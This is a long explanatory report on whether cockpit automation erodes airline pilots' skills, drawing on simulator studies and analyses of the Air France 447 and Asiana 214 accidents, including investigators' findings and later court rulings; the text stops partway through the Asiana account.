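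Only one pilot got through without an error. Among the others:

- Seven misplaced the missed approach point, where a pilot who can't see the runway has to give up the landing.
- Six did not fly the published heading for the missed approach.
- Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart.
- Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude that they had read on the chart and said aloud. One of them did so twice.
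- Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.

All but one of the pilots tuned the beacon correctly and all but one reached it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. Their mistakes came from not checking the chart regularly to work out where they were and what had to happen next. The computer had been doing that part of navigation for them.

The pilots made 27 errors in 160 opportunities across all tasks, or 17%, compared with 10% for hand-flying on raw data. That gap is smaller than the usual description of one skill as intact and the other as faded suggests. Some of the errors also share a cause, because the four pilots who never set the final course were among the seven who misplaced the missed approach point.

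The two skills differ more clearly in the size of the errors. Pilots who missed an altitude while navigating by beacon missed it by 4,686 feet on average, compared with 732 feet in the raw-data arrival. This fits Gardlin and Sitterley's point about feedback, since nothing in the cockpit shows a pilot that a descent should have begun two minutes ago.

The pilots had also practised the two skills unequally. Eleven of the 16 said that, beyond their normal takeoffs and landings, they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on to maintain their skills. They had no comparable practice in navigating by beacon. So the experiment can't show that cognitive skill fades faster than hand-eye skill after the same amount of disuse.

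### Three instrument failures without an alert

Casner and colleagues then gave the pilots three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the system that would normally have warned them. In two, one instrument on the pilot's own side was wrong while others in the cockpit still worked. In the third, the experimenters blocked the sensors that measure air pressure outside the aircraft, so every airspeed reading was wrong.

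| Failure | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Unreliable airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. All five pilots who didn't cross-check the altimeter left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who cross-checked it. Those seven either checked too late or still believed the faulty instrument after checking.

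The airspeed failure was the most dangerous. The stall warning on a 747 is a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when the wing is close to stalling. The pilots set it off 4.6 times on average, but eight had no more than two warnings and the other eight had between four and 13. After the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, the most important step in a stall recovery, and five added thrust.

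The paper treats this as a problem of recognising and handling faults, and classes it with cognitive skill. Yet 15 of the 16 diagnosed the failure at some point, and 15 came close to a stall. Cross-checking couldn't give them a correct speed, because there was none in the cockpit. To stay safe, a pilot has to hold a sensible combination of nose attitude and engine power, and that takes hand-flying as well as diagnosis. The result therefore doesn't sit neatly on either side of the division between hand-eye and cognitive skill. (The crew of Air France 447 also faced unreliable airspeed, though in their case the correct speed soon returned.)

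Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised responding to puzzling instrument indications in their airline's training. They did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, and that this practice doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. That's plausible, but a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate benefit.

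It is less clear for fault diagnosis than for navigation that the pilots had lost a skill they once had. Three of the 16 did not report considerable early training in recognising strange indications, and few pilots are likely to have met many such failures in service, so some may never have been good at diagnosing them.

### Where the pilots' attention went

About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They answered 1 for the task at hand, 2 for broader thoughts about the flight, such as planning ahead, and 3 for anything unrelated to the flight. The share of unrelated thoughts was 20% with full automation, 12% with the flight director on and 7% on raw data. In the navigation test, it was 20% with the flight management computer and 5% without it.

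These differences fit the prediction that attention wanders more when more of the automation is on, but *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014) gives it less support. Casner and Schooler asked 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots to fly an arrival into New York with as much automation as they liked. The pilots could let the flight management computer plan and fly the descent, or plan it themselves and select each altitude and speed on a panel. Those who left the descent to the computer did more thinking ahead (56% of answers, against 29%), and unrelated thoughts were about equally common in both cases (18%, against 21%).

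Off-task thought made up 21% of pilots' answers while they were on course to meet the altitude and speed restrictions, and 7% while they were missing them. It made up 2% when one of the pilots was operating the automation and 25% when neither was. The comparison between levels of automation is fairly weak, since the pilots chose their own level and gave only 24 of their 144 answers under the lower one. Still, the two experiments are compatible if having something to do holds a pilot's attention. Flying by hand keeps pilots continuously occupied, while both ways of flying the New York arrival left long gaps between tasks.

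Casner and Schooler don't regard all mind-wandering as harmful. People's minds wander for about 30% of their waking lives, and the pilots' minds mostly wandered when they had attention to spare. They also thought the true rate on long flights was likely to be higher, because the pilots in the study were busy and knew they were being evaluated.

In the 16-pilot experiment, pilots who reported more off-task thoughts made more navigation errors (r = .56, or 31% of the variation) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (r = .76, or 58%). Off-task thought did not correlate significantly with hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues propose that pilots who habitually stop keeping track of what the automation is doing lose the skills that keeping track would have maintained.

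With 16 pilots, these correlations are very imprecise. An approximate 95% confidence interval comes from transforming $r$ to

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

adding and subtracting $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and transforming back. For navigation errors the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.83, and for stall warnings from 0.42 to 0.91. Off-task thought could thus account for less than 1% of the variation in navigation errors or for more than two thirds. A few pilots with ten or more stall warnings also have a lot of influence on the larger correlation, and the paper reports a correlation of this kind for only one of the three failures.

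Even a precise correlation wouldn't show that inattention had caused the loss of skill:

- The experimenters measured attention on one day. The hypothesis is about habits over years, and a pilot who drifts can miss a descent today without having lost any ability to navigate.
- Something else may cause both. A pilot who is tired, or who takes a simulator session less seriously, will probably drift more and also make more errors.
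- Causation could run from skill to attention. A pilot who can no longer follow what the computer is doing has less to think about while it flies.

One alternative explanation, that trouble with the task made pilots' minds wander, seems unlikely because the New York pilots reported fewer unrelated thoughts while they were missing their restrictions.

An experiment could have some pilots actively check the computer's navigation for several months and compare them with pilots who fly as usual. Casner and colleagues call for research of this kind, but doubt whether people can become much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

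### Expected and unexpected emergencies

Pilots can also perform badly at a skill they still have. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 working 747 pilots emergencies in a simulator. When the emergencies came the way pilots practise them, all 18 responded correctly, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* lists the events as a stall, low-level wind shear and an engine failure on takeoff, and adds that surprised pilots responded more slowly.

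An emergency in an unfamiliar form may be harder to handle as well as more surprising. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, separated surprise from difficulty by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Half met the surprise version first. All had just practised stall recovery in the same simulator. To create the surprise, the experimenters told the pilots that the session had moved on to a study of sensory illusions, then asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall began.

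With a warning, 16 pilots correctly began by pushing the nose down, before any strong roll or rudder input, compared with six without one. Without the warning, the number who lowered the nose firmly enough, and for long enough, to avoid late or repeated stall warnings fell from ten to five. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although part of that delay must come from looking away to answer the question. All the pilots recovered safely in both conditions.

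Forgetting can't explain this difference, since the pilots had performed the recovery minutes earlier. The instrument failures in the 747 experiment also came without warning, so some of the poor results may reflect surprise rather than lost skill. This objection applies less to the navigation results, because the pilots knew they had to find their way by beacon.

Surprise also helps to explain why ordinary practice may not protect pilots. In the FAA-funded review *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) call traditional trained responses brittle and argue that modern aircraft can get into too many different states for checklists to cover. Training pilots to handle surprise may help somewhat. For *Startle Effect Management*, the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR and the airline KLM taught a simple technique to 40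 volunteer pilots, who then gathered information more effectively after unexpected events. The pilots would need more repetition for the benefit to last.

### Why experts miss automation failures

Research on monitoring covers many kinds of automated system besides aircraft. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is the standard account. It distinguishes complacency, in which people check an automated system too little, from automation bias, in which they rely too heavily on a decision aid. People with automation bias may overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it, or follow the aid's advice when it's wrong.

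Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which also occurs in teams. If so, a pilot whose skills have not declined could still miss a failure, so a missed failure is not in itself evidence of skill decay.

Complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated system for their attention. The mind-wandering in the New York arrival had nearly the opposite cause, since it peaked when neither pilot was operating the automation. Monitoring can therefore fail both when the crew are too busy and when they have too little to do, so lightening the workload would help with complacency but might make mind-wandering worse. Casner and Schooler mention an easy remedy for drifting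 attention. In an earlier study, even perfunctory conversation about where the aircraft was and where it was going restored pilots' awareness of their position.

In a later talk at NASA, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) argued that people benefit from automation while it works, but that the more automation there is, the more harm it does when it fails. Wickens drew on experiments with a robotic arm and with an imperfect aid for air traffic controllers.

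The pilots in the 747 experiment noticed the faults but had trouble deciding which source to believe. In the altimeter failure, 12 of them followed their own faulty instrument and disregarded the flight director, which was right. This isn't how people who trust automation too much would be expected to behave. A general instruction to pay more attention wouldn't teach pilots how to decide which source to believe.

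### Why hand-flying looked intact in one experiment and eroded in others

Casner's finding that hand skills were mostly intact seems to conflict with the work of Ebbatson, Gillen and Haslbeck. Much of the conflict comes from how each study defined an error. On the ILS, Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a needle reached the end of its scale, well beyond the one-dot limit in the Airbus experiments. Under Casner's scoring, the average long-haul captain in those experiments and a short-haul first officer who flew twice as precisely would both have had perfect approaches.

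The raw results are not far apart either. Two or three of the 16 pilots in the 747 experiment left a beam completely, and about a quarter of the long-haul captains exceeded the much stricter Airbus limit. These results are not evidence that the 747 pilots flew better by hand.

Haslbeck and Ebbatson compared pilots who had different amounts of practice, whereas Casner compared the same pilots with the flight director on and off. Only two of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, so the experiment was very unlikely to show whether such practice helps. The 16 were also volunteers, who may be more confident than average about their flying.

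"Intact" in Casner's paper means that pilots flying by hand rarely made errors large enough to matter in operation. The other studies mostly use "eroded" to mean less precise than the flying of pilots with more practice or, in Gillen's case, below the certification standard. A long-haul pilot's skills can easily fit both descriptions. The main exception is missed-approach speeds, where errors on raw data were probably frequent even by Casner's lenient standard.

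The studies show fairly consistently that airline pilots keep enough hand-eye skill for most routine manoeuvres but lose some precision. The evidence that navigation suffers more comes mainly from one experiment with 16 pilots, plus the low grades for holding in Gillen's test. A greater decline in navigation is plausible because the errors were so large and these pilots had once navigated without the computer for thousands of hours. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings on hand-flying depend on pilots having mastered it early, and may not hold if training puts less emphasis on basic control and scanning.

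## The loss of Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had switched itself off before the crash. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, worked from both flight recorders, which a search team raised from the seabed almost two years later. The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) puts much more weight on what the pilots had never practised, on surprise and on the design of the cockpit than on the simpler explanation that the pilots no longer knew how to fly after years of relying on the autopilot.

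### The crew and the weather

The flight was long enough to need three pilots, so that each could rest. At 02:02 (all times are UTC) the captain left the cockpit for a break, and the two copilots stayed at the controls.

| Pilot | Age | Flying hours | Hours on this type | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain (resting) | 58 | 10,988 | 1,747 | 3 |
| Copilot in left seat (monitoring) | 37 | 6,547 | 4,479 | 2 |
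| Copilot in right seat (flying) | 32 | 2,936 | 807 | 1 |

The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet towards a belt of tropical storm clouds. The pilot flying had repeatedly talked about climbing out of the cloud layer, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to climb much higher. The captain did not respond to his concern and left no instructions for crossing the storm belt. At about 02:08 the copilots turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar, and slowed slightly.

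### From the autopilot disconnection to the sea

Airliners measure their speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes in which the oncoming air builds up pressure. The A330 has three heated probes. Ice crystals probably collected in the tubes faster than the heating could clear them, and the measured pressure dropped. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had hardly slowed down. The false speed also made the displayed altitude drop by roughly 300 feet.

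At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings no longer agreed, and the autothrust soon followed. The flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", two sets of rules the A330's computers use to turn sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law the computers keep the aircraft from stalling even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The version of alternate law that was now active lacks this protection, and it also changes how the aircraft responds when the pilot rolls it.

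The pilot flying took over at once. A gust had rolled the aircraft 8 degrees to the right, and the pilot corrected this by moving the stick sideways, nearly from stop to stop, but also pulled the nose up. The nose rose to 11 degrees above the horizon, compared with 2.5 degrees in the cruise, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. When the BEA simulated the flight without pilot inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

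The stall warning, a synthetic voice calling "stall", sounded twice in the first ten seconds, each time for less than a second. The monitoring pilot asked what it was, said they had lost the speeds, and began to read out failure messages. The monitoring pilot then noticed that the aircraft was climbing and repeatedly told the pilot flying to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but only enough to slow the climb. The monitoring pilot went back to the failure, then tried to call the captain.

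By this time the speed on the left-hand display was correct again, after being wrong for 29 seconds. The standby display was wrong for 54 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61. The monitoring pilot had accidentally prolonged the error on the right-hand display by switching it to another source just as its own was about to become valid.

At 02:10:51 the stall warning sounded again, this time for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up, although recovery required lowering it. The aircraft shook, reached its highest point and began to fall.

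| Time since disconnection | Altitude (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Angle of attack | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 35,000 | 275 | about 2.5° | two short bursts soon after |
| 0:31 | 37,000, climbing | 223 | below 5° | silent |
| 0:46 | 37,500, climbing | no figure | 6° | starts |
| about 1:00 | 38,000, the highest point | 185 | 16° | sounding |
| 1:40 | 35,000, falling | invalid | over 40° | stops |
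| 4:23 | sea level | invalid or very low | over 35° whenever valid | on and off |

The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was close to the altitude it had been at when the captain left, but it was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning stopped within seconds.

The stall warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. These sensors need enough airflow to be reliable, so to prevent false alarms, the designers had the computers reject their readings and silence the warning when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots. But flight 447 was now falling so steeply with its nose up that very little air entered the speed probes from the front.

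The pilots therefore got reversed feedback. Lowering the nose could raise the measured speed above 60 knots and start the stall warning, while raising it would stop the warning. The warning came back ten times, and at least twice the pilot flying seems to have reacted by pulling up. By about 02:12 this probably no longer mattered. The BEA thought that only an extremely determined crew who understood the situation could perhaps still have recovered.

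None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the water with its nose 16 degrees up at 02:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

### What the climb cost

The climb turned a short loss of speed readings into a stall. An aircraft that climbs without extra thrust pays for the height with speed. Ignoring drag, its speed after climbing by $\Delta h$ is

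$$v_2 = \sqrt{v_1^2 - 2g\,\Delta h}$$

An A330 at Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet moves through the air at about 240 metres per second. After a climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres) it has

$$\sqrt{240^2 - 2 \times 9.81 \times 914} \approx 199 \text{ metres per second}$$

so the climb costs roughly 40 metres per second, or 80 knots.

The cockpit displays lower speeds than these because its instruments measure air pressure, and the air is thin at that height. On the cockpit's scale, the calculated speed falls from about 272 knots to roughly 210, but the recorded speed near the top of the climb was 185. Drag probably explains most of the difference, since it increases a lot at high angles of attack. Low thrust also contributed. The engines were at 84% when level flight needed 95%, because the crew had just slowed down and the thrust had then locked at the lower setting for the first part of the climb.

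The pilots had little margin, because at cruising altitude the stall warning comes on only about 40 knots below normal speed and about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle of attack. The aircraft was already too high for its engines to hold it there even at full thrust, so it had to descend.

Air France's aeronautical manual gave its pilots 38 pages on the theory of high-altitude flight. The BEA thought a working understanding of that theory could have helped the copilots considerably, because they would have known how quickly a steep climb would slow the aircraft.

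### Errors in common retellings

Short accounts of the accident tend to get some of the following wrong:

- **The weather.** A picture caption in DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) places the crash in an Atlantic storm. There were powerful storm clouds along the route, but the recorded turbulence was light, and the BEA found nothing exceptional about the weather for that region in June.
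- **The probes.** The trade magazine Airways lists the stall as a result of the iced probes, along with the unreliable speeds and the autopilot disconnection. Wrong speed readings don't make an aircraft stall, and this one would have stayed close to its altitude if the pilot had not pulled the nose up.
- **The missing speeds.** The pilots did not lack a correct airspeed for the whole four minutes. One display was right again 15 seconds before the long stall warning began, and about 15 seconds into the warning all three agreed. The speeds became invalid again later because of the stall.
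- **The stick.** The pilot flying pulled back for much of the time, but not all of it. The recorders show several nose-down inputs, both during the climb and during the fall.
- **Deference to the captain.** DW also mentions the theory that copilots hesitate to contradict their superiors. The captain was out of the cockpit until after the aircraft had stalled. Of the two copilots, the more experienced one was monitoring, and did tell the other to descend.

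A more important error concerns the main point of most retellings, that automation had eroded the pilots' skill. That claim is partly right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for other explanations.

### Whether the pilots had lost a skill

The BEA's evidence on training mostly suggests that the pilots had never acquired the skills they needed, not that those skills had faded.

The copilots had never trained in hand-flying at high altitude, and they had little chance to learn it on regular flights because airlines require the autopilot at that height. An A330 reacts differently in thin air, and the pilot flying also had to handle an unfamiliar control law. A pilot who had flown hundreds of approaches by hand that year would still have been new to this task.

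The copilots had almost as little training in stalls. They had learned about them on light aircraft at the start of their careers and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the Airbus A320, in 1998 and 2004. In those sessions they flew at low altitude and knew that the warning was coming. The airline's regular training did not cover stalls again. Airbus's training manual called practice in recovering from unusual attitudes superfluous, because the computers would protect the aircraft. Simulators couldn't have taught the whole recovery, since they reproduced only the approach to a stall and not a fully developed one.

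This may explain why the pilot flying chose full thrust and a nose-up attitude. The A330's stall procedure for takeoff includes a pitch of 12.5 degrees, and the BEA suggested that the pilot might have remembered that figure but not that it applied only near the ground. If so, the pilot remembered the training fairly well, but it was for the wrong altitude.

Each copilot had practised handling unreliable airspeed once on the A330, the monitoring pilot in December 2008 and the pilot flying on 2 February 2009. In that exercise, the airspeed readings became unreliable just after takeoff, the aircraft stayed in normal law, and no failure messages appeared. Air France pilots told the BEA that it involved little or no surprise. On the accident flight, the failure came with a stream of messages and warnings.

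The pilot flying may also have forgotten some of the procedure, since he had last done the exercise 119 days earlier. Students in the experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues got noticeably worse at procedures after almost exactly the same interval. But crews at other airlines also failed to use the procedure, so one pilot's forgetting can't be the main explanation.

The best evidence for skill decay comes from an internal Air France commission, which in 2006 reviewed the airline's accidents and incidents since 1985. Two thirds of them had happened on long-haul flights. The commission found that "piloting abilities of long-haul and/or ab initio pilots are sometimes weak". Ab initio pilots are those who trained for airline flying from the start. For long-haul pilots, the finding fits decay and agrees with the simulator studies by Haslbeck and colleagues. Ab initio pilots may never have acquired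 the skill, an explanation that fits the finding at least as well as decay does. The commission also noted a loss of general aeronautical knowledge, but the BEA's summary gives no earlier measurements that would show a decline.

The pilots of flight 447 had done little recent hand-flying. Each had made one to three landings in the 30 days before the accident, which left them about as short of practice as the long-haul pilots in those studies. They might well have flown a less precise approach than short-haul pilots. It's much less clear that more landings would have helped them at 37,000 feet.

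The pilots' ability to recognise a stall is more likely to have decayed. All three had learned to do it early on, and the pilot flying also held a glider licence. After that, a typical airline pilot experiences the approach to a stall only a few times in a career. The BEA pointed out that the safety system rested on the assumption that pilots would keep this skill without practice.

Even so, we can't conclude from the accident that the crew's manual flying skill had faded. The experiment by Landman and colleagues showed that surprise can impair a stall recovery that pilots have just practised, so the crew of flight 447 could have failed even with their skill intact.

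Automation probably contributed to the accident by limiting the pilots' skill, mostly because it removed the chance to learn. The BEA wrote that training did not make up for the lack of hand-flying at high altitude or of experience on conventional aircraft, and that it limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic skills. An airline that concluded that pilots lose skills they don't practice would give them more of the practice they already get, which wouldn't have included anything like this situation.

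### How other crews handled iced probes

If this crew had lost skills that other crews still had, those crews should have handled the same failure clearly better. They controlled the aircraft better, but most were not much better at diagnosing the problem.

The BEA compared reports and statements from crews in 17 similar events. The crews found it hard to analyse the situation, and they rarely called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Some had trouble choosing a procedure because there were so many warnings. Others saw no use for the airspeed procedure, since its title referred to doubtful speeds and they were sure theirs were wrong. Crews noticed the stall warning, but it surprised them, and many thought it inconsistent with what the aircraft was doing.

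For 13 events, two of which were also among the 17, the BEA had recorded flight data:

- The autopilot disconnected in all 13.
- The stall warning sounded in nine.
- Four crews did not recognise the failure as unreliable airspeed.
- None of the crews appears to have carried out the procedure, including the steps that pilots are supposed to know by heart.
- The speeds stayed wrong for up to three minutes and 20 seconds, longer than on flight 447.
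- No aircraft left its flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes in which it can safely fly.

Apart from some deliberate descents, the crews kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet. Several gave priority to holding a sensible attitude and thrust, which is most of what the procedure requires. Other crews also failed to call for the procedure, but only the crew of flight 447 made a sustained climb.

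The comparison is only limited evidence of how unusual the crew was. If the chance of losing control in such an event were $p$, the probability of no losses in 13 events would be $(1-p)^{13}$, which drops below 5% only when $p$ is above about 0.21. So the 13 events are compatible with anything from a tiny risk to a loss of control in one event out of five. They were also not a random sample, since the BEA could only study events for which it had enough data.

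At least one other crew reacted in a similar way at first. In November 2003, an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM lost its speeds at 36,000 feet. Both pilots pulled up, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose reached 13 degrees. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard. The ride was violent, with forces on the aircraft varying between almost twice normal gravity and slightly less than zero, but the altitude changed by less than 600 feet. (The BEA kept this event out of the 13 because it had no crew report.)

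The BEA could fairly easily explain the first pull on the stick as a reaction to surprise and the false drop in altitude, but it had more trouble explaining why the pilot flying kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on the roll and the messages, or may have been carrying out, more or less unconsciously, the earlier plan to climb out of the clouds. Turbulence may also have masked the aircraft's response. The BEA couldn't choose between these explanations, and only some of them involve skill.

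Most pilots in Casner's unreliable-airspeed test lowered the nose after their first stall warning. This is some evidence that experienced pilots usually respond correctly, although they flew a different aircraft from Air France 447's, one that warned of a stall with a stick shaker instead of a voice.

### Surprise and the cockpit displays

The BEA concluded that surprise played a major role. The pilot flying was already anxious about the weather, it was night, and the quiet cruise had not prepared either copilot for a sudden alarm. They then had to think while an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the long stall warning. Research on hearing under workload suggests that people in such conditions can fail to notice even a loud alarm, particularly if it conflicts with what they see.

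The displays did not show the pilots what had failed. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. One message gave a maximum speed but none gave a minimum, which may have led the pilot flying to worry about going too fast. About 50 seconds after the long stall warning began, he said he had an impression of speed, reduced thrust to idle, and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pilots learn in theory classes that shaking can be a sign of excessive speed as well as a stall, but on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

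The flight director made matters worse. Its bars disappeared when the airspeeds became invalid and reappeared automatically whenever two speeds agreed, but in a different mode. Before the failure, the bars had directed the pilot to hold 35,000 feet. For 49 of the 54 seconds of the long stall warning, they directed a climb at 1,400 feet per minute. The crew never called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which includes switching the flight director off.

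The BEA thought the pilot flying probably tried to follow the flight director's bars, though the recorder data can't confirm or rule this out. If so, automation may have harmed the pilot's flying by creating a habit. A pilot who follows the bars on nearly every flight may keep following them under stress, even if they could still fly well without them. Practice without the flight director, the usual remedy for skill decay, might weaken this habit even if no skill had decayed. But ignoring the flight director would be a bad general rule, since its guidance was correct in Casner's altimeter failure.

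Apart from the voice warning and the shaking, the pilots had few signs that the aircraft was stalling. The A330 did not display the angle of attack, and the marker that normally shows the stall speed had disappeared along with the valid speed readings. The pilots may also have distrusted the longer warning because of the two short ones at the beginning.

### Warnings from earlier incidents

Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews reported nine incidents of lost airspeed readings in cruise on the A330 and the related A340. They mentioned the stall warning in seven of these reports. Two captains added that the failure could be destabilising because a crew had to make sense of so much at once. After the accident, the airline searched its flight data and found six more incidents that nobody had reported in this way.

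The airline and Airbus treated the problem mainly as a fault in the probes. Air France asked Airbus for a solution several times, and in April 2009 decided to replace the probes on its whole long-haul fleet. The first new probes arrived on 26 May, and mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May. The aircraft that crashed two days later still had the old type.

Much less happened on the training side. In November 2008, Air France sent its A330 and A340 pilots a note that described six of the incidents but did not repeat the procedure. The airline had concluded that autumn that the incidents posed no immediate threat to safety, which was reasonable given that every crew had kept control. But the airline, Airbus and the authorities all relied on the procedure as the safeguard, and because the outcomes had been good, they did not notice that crews were repeatedly failing to use it.

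### What the BEA recommended for training

The BEA made 41 recommendations, on subjects from flight recorders to sea rescue. Werfelman (2012), in *Expect the Unexpected*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, singled out preparing crews for unusual and unexpected events as the main demand on training. The BEA asked the European aviation safety agency to ensure that:

- pilots regularly practise flying the approach to a stall and the recovery by hand, including at high altitude
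- they practise in all of the aircraft's control laws
- practical exercises check that they understand the physics of flight
- simulator scenarios include surprise, and simulators reproduce abnormal situations more faithfully
- crews learn to work together when something unexpected happens
- instructors meet a high common standard
- copilots who stand in for a resting captain meet additional criteria

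In these recommendations, the BEA wanted pilots to practise specific situations that they would otherwise almost never meet. It did not ask airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights. That is consistent with its findings, because routine hand-flying takes place at low altitude, in normal law and without surprises.

The BEA's other recommendations on equipment included a visual stall warning, a dedicated message when the computers detect a speed failure, and a review of how the flight director reappears and when the stall warning goes silent. The BEA also asked the European and US authorities to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display. Finally, it wanted incident reports to include a mandatory analysis of how crews had behaved, so that a procedure nobody uses would be noticed sooner.

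In the summer of 2009, before the final report came out, Air France added a simulator session that covered high-altitude flight in alternate law, an approach to a stall with the warning sounding, and the unreliable-airspeed manoeuvre in cruise. The airline could evidently have taught much of this missing material before the accident with the simulators it had. Some of the BEA's recommendations later became regulations.

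### The court cases

The BEA investigates to improve safety and doesn't assign blame. French courts reached opposite conclusions about whether Air France and Airbus were criminally responsible.

Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019 for lack of evidence, but the victims' families appealed and a trial began in 2022. According to Airways, the prosecutors argued that a conviction was impossible. In April 2023, the court acquitted both companies. It found them negligent but concluded that nobody could prove their negligence had caused the crash.

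The prosecutors nevertheless appealed because they wanted to let the appeals procedure run its full course, Arab News reported in *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). The second trial lasted eight weeks between September and December 2025. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, held them "solely and entirely responsible", and fined each €225,000, the maximum for a company.

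Airways reports that the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training. The court's reasoning on training is close to the BEA's, since it concerns what the companies had failed to teach, not what the pilots had forgotten.

The BEA's findings don't support the word "solely", since they include the pilots' own inputs among the causes. But the court was ruling on criminal responsibility, and it can hold the companies responsible for sending out a badly prepared crew while accepting that the crew stalled the aircraft. The companies had denied any criminal liability and blamed pilot error.

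Both companies said in May 2026 that they would appeal again. Airbus said it would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. That court will review only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly, not the facts of the crash. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial.

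## Other accidents, pilot surveys and flight records

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall at San Francisco airport on 6 July 2013, killing three of the 307 people on board. After the crash, US investigators called for more manual flying on ordinary flights, which the BEA had not done after Air France 447. The Asiana crash is probably better evidence than Air France 447 that too little hand-flying can contribute to an accident, though skill explains only part of this accident too.

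### Asiana 214

The weather was good enough for a visual approach, but the airport's glideslope was out of service, so the crew had no radio beam to guide their descent. The pilot flying was a captain who was still training on the 777. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he had 9,684 flying hours, but only 33.5 on this type. He had made ILS approaches on all his earlier 777 flights with an instructor. This was his first visual approach without a glideslope in a real 777, and he felt stressed about it.

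Air traffic control asked the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 to maintain 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The crew managed the descent badly and were well above the normal path by that point. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what followed in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to an altitude set on a control panel. The crew had set an altitude higher than the aircraft's current one, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. He misunderstood how the systems interacted and did not realise that he had turned off speed control. The monitoring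 pilot and a third pilot who was observing did not notice either.

The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. If both flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to a mode that held the approach speed of 137 knots. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then switching the monitoring pilot's on again. This crew loosely followed the habit, but the two switches were never off at the same time.

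At 500 feet the speed was exactly 137 knots but falling quickly. The engines were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing here. They continued, and the lights beside the runway soon showed they were too low. At about 200 feet they realised they were low and slow. The monitoring pilot called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, and added thrust, according to *Operational Factors*, a presentation by an NTSB investigator.

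By then it was too late to climb away. At a given angle of attack, lift is proportional to the square of airspeed, so the slower aircraft had only

$$\left(\frac{110}{137}\right)^2 \approx 0.64$$

of the lift it would have had at the correct speed. The only immediate way to make up the difference was to raise the nose and increase the angle of attack, which brought the wing close to a stall. The control column was fully back and the stick shaker was vibrating. The aircraft did have a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruise, where a crew has much more height in which to recover.

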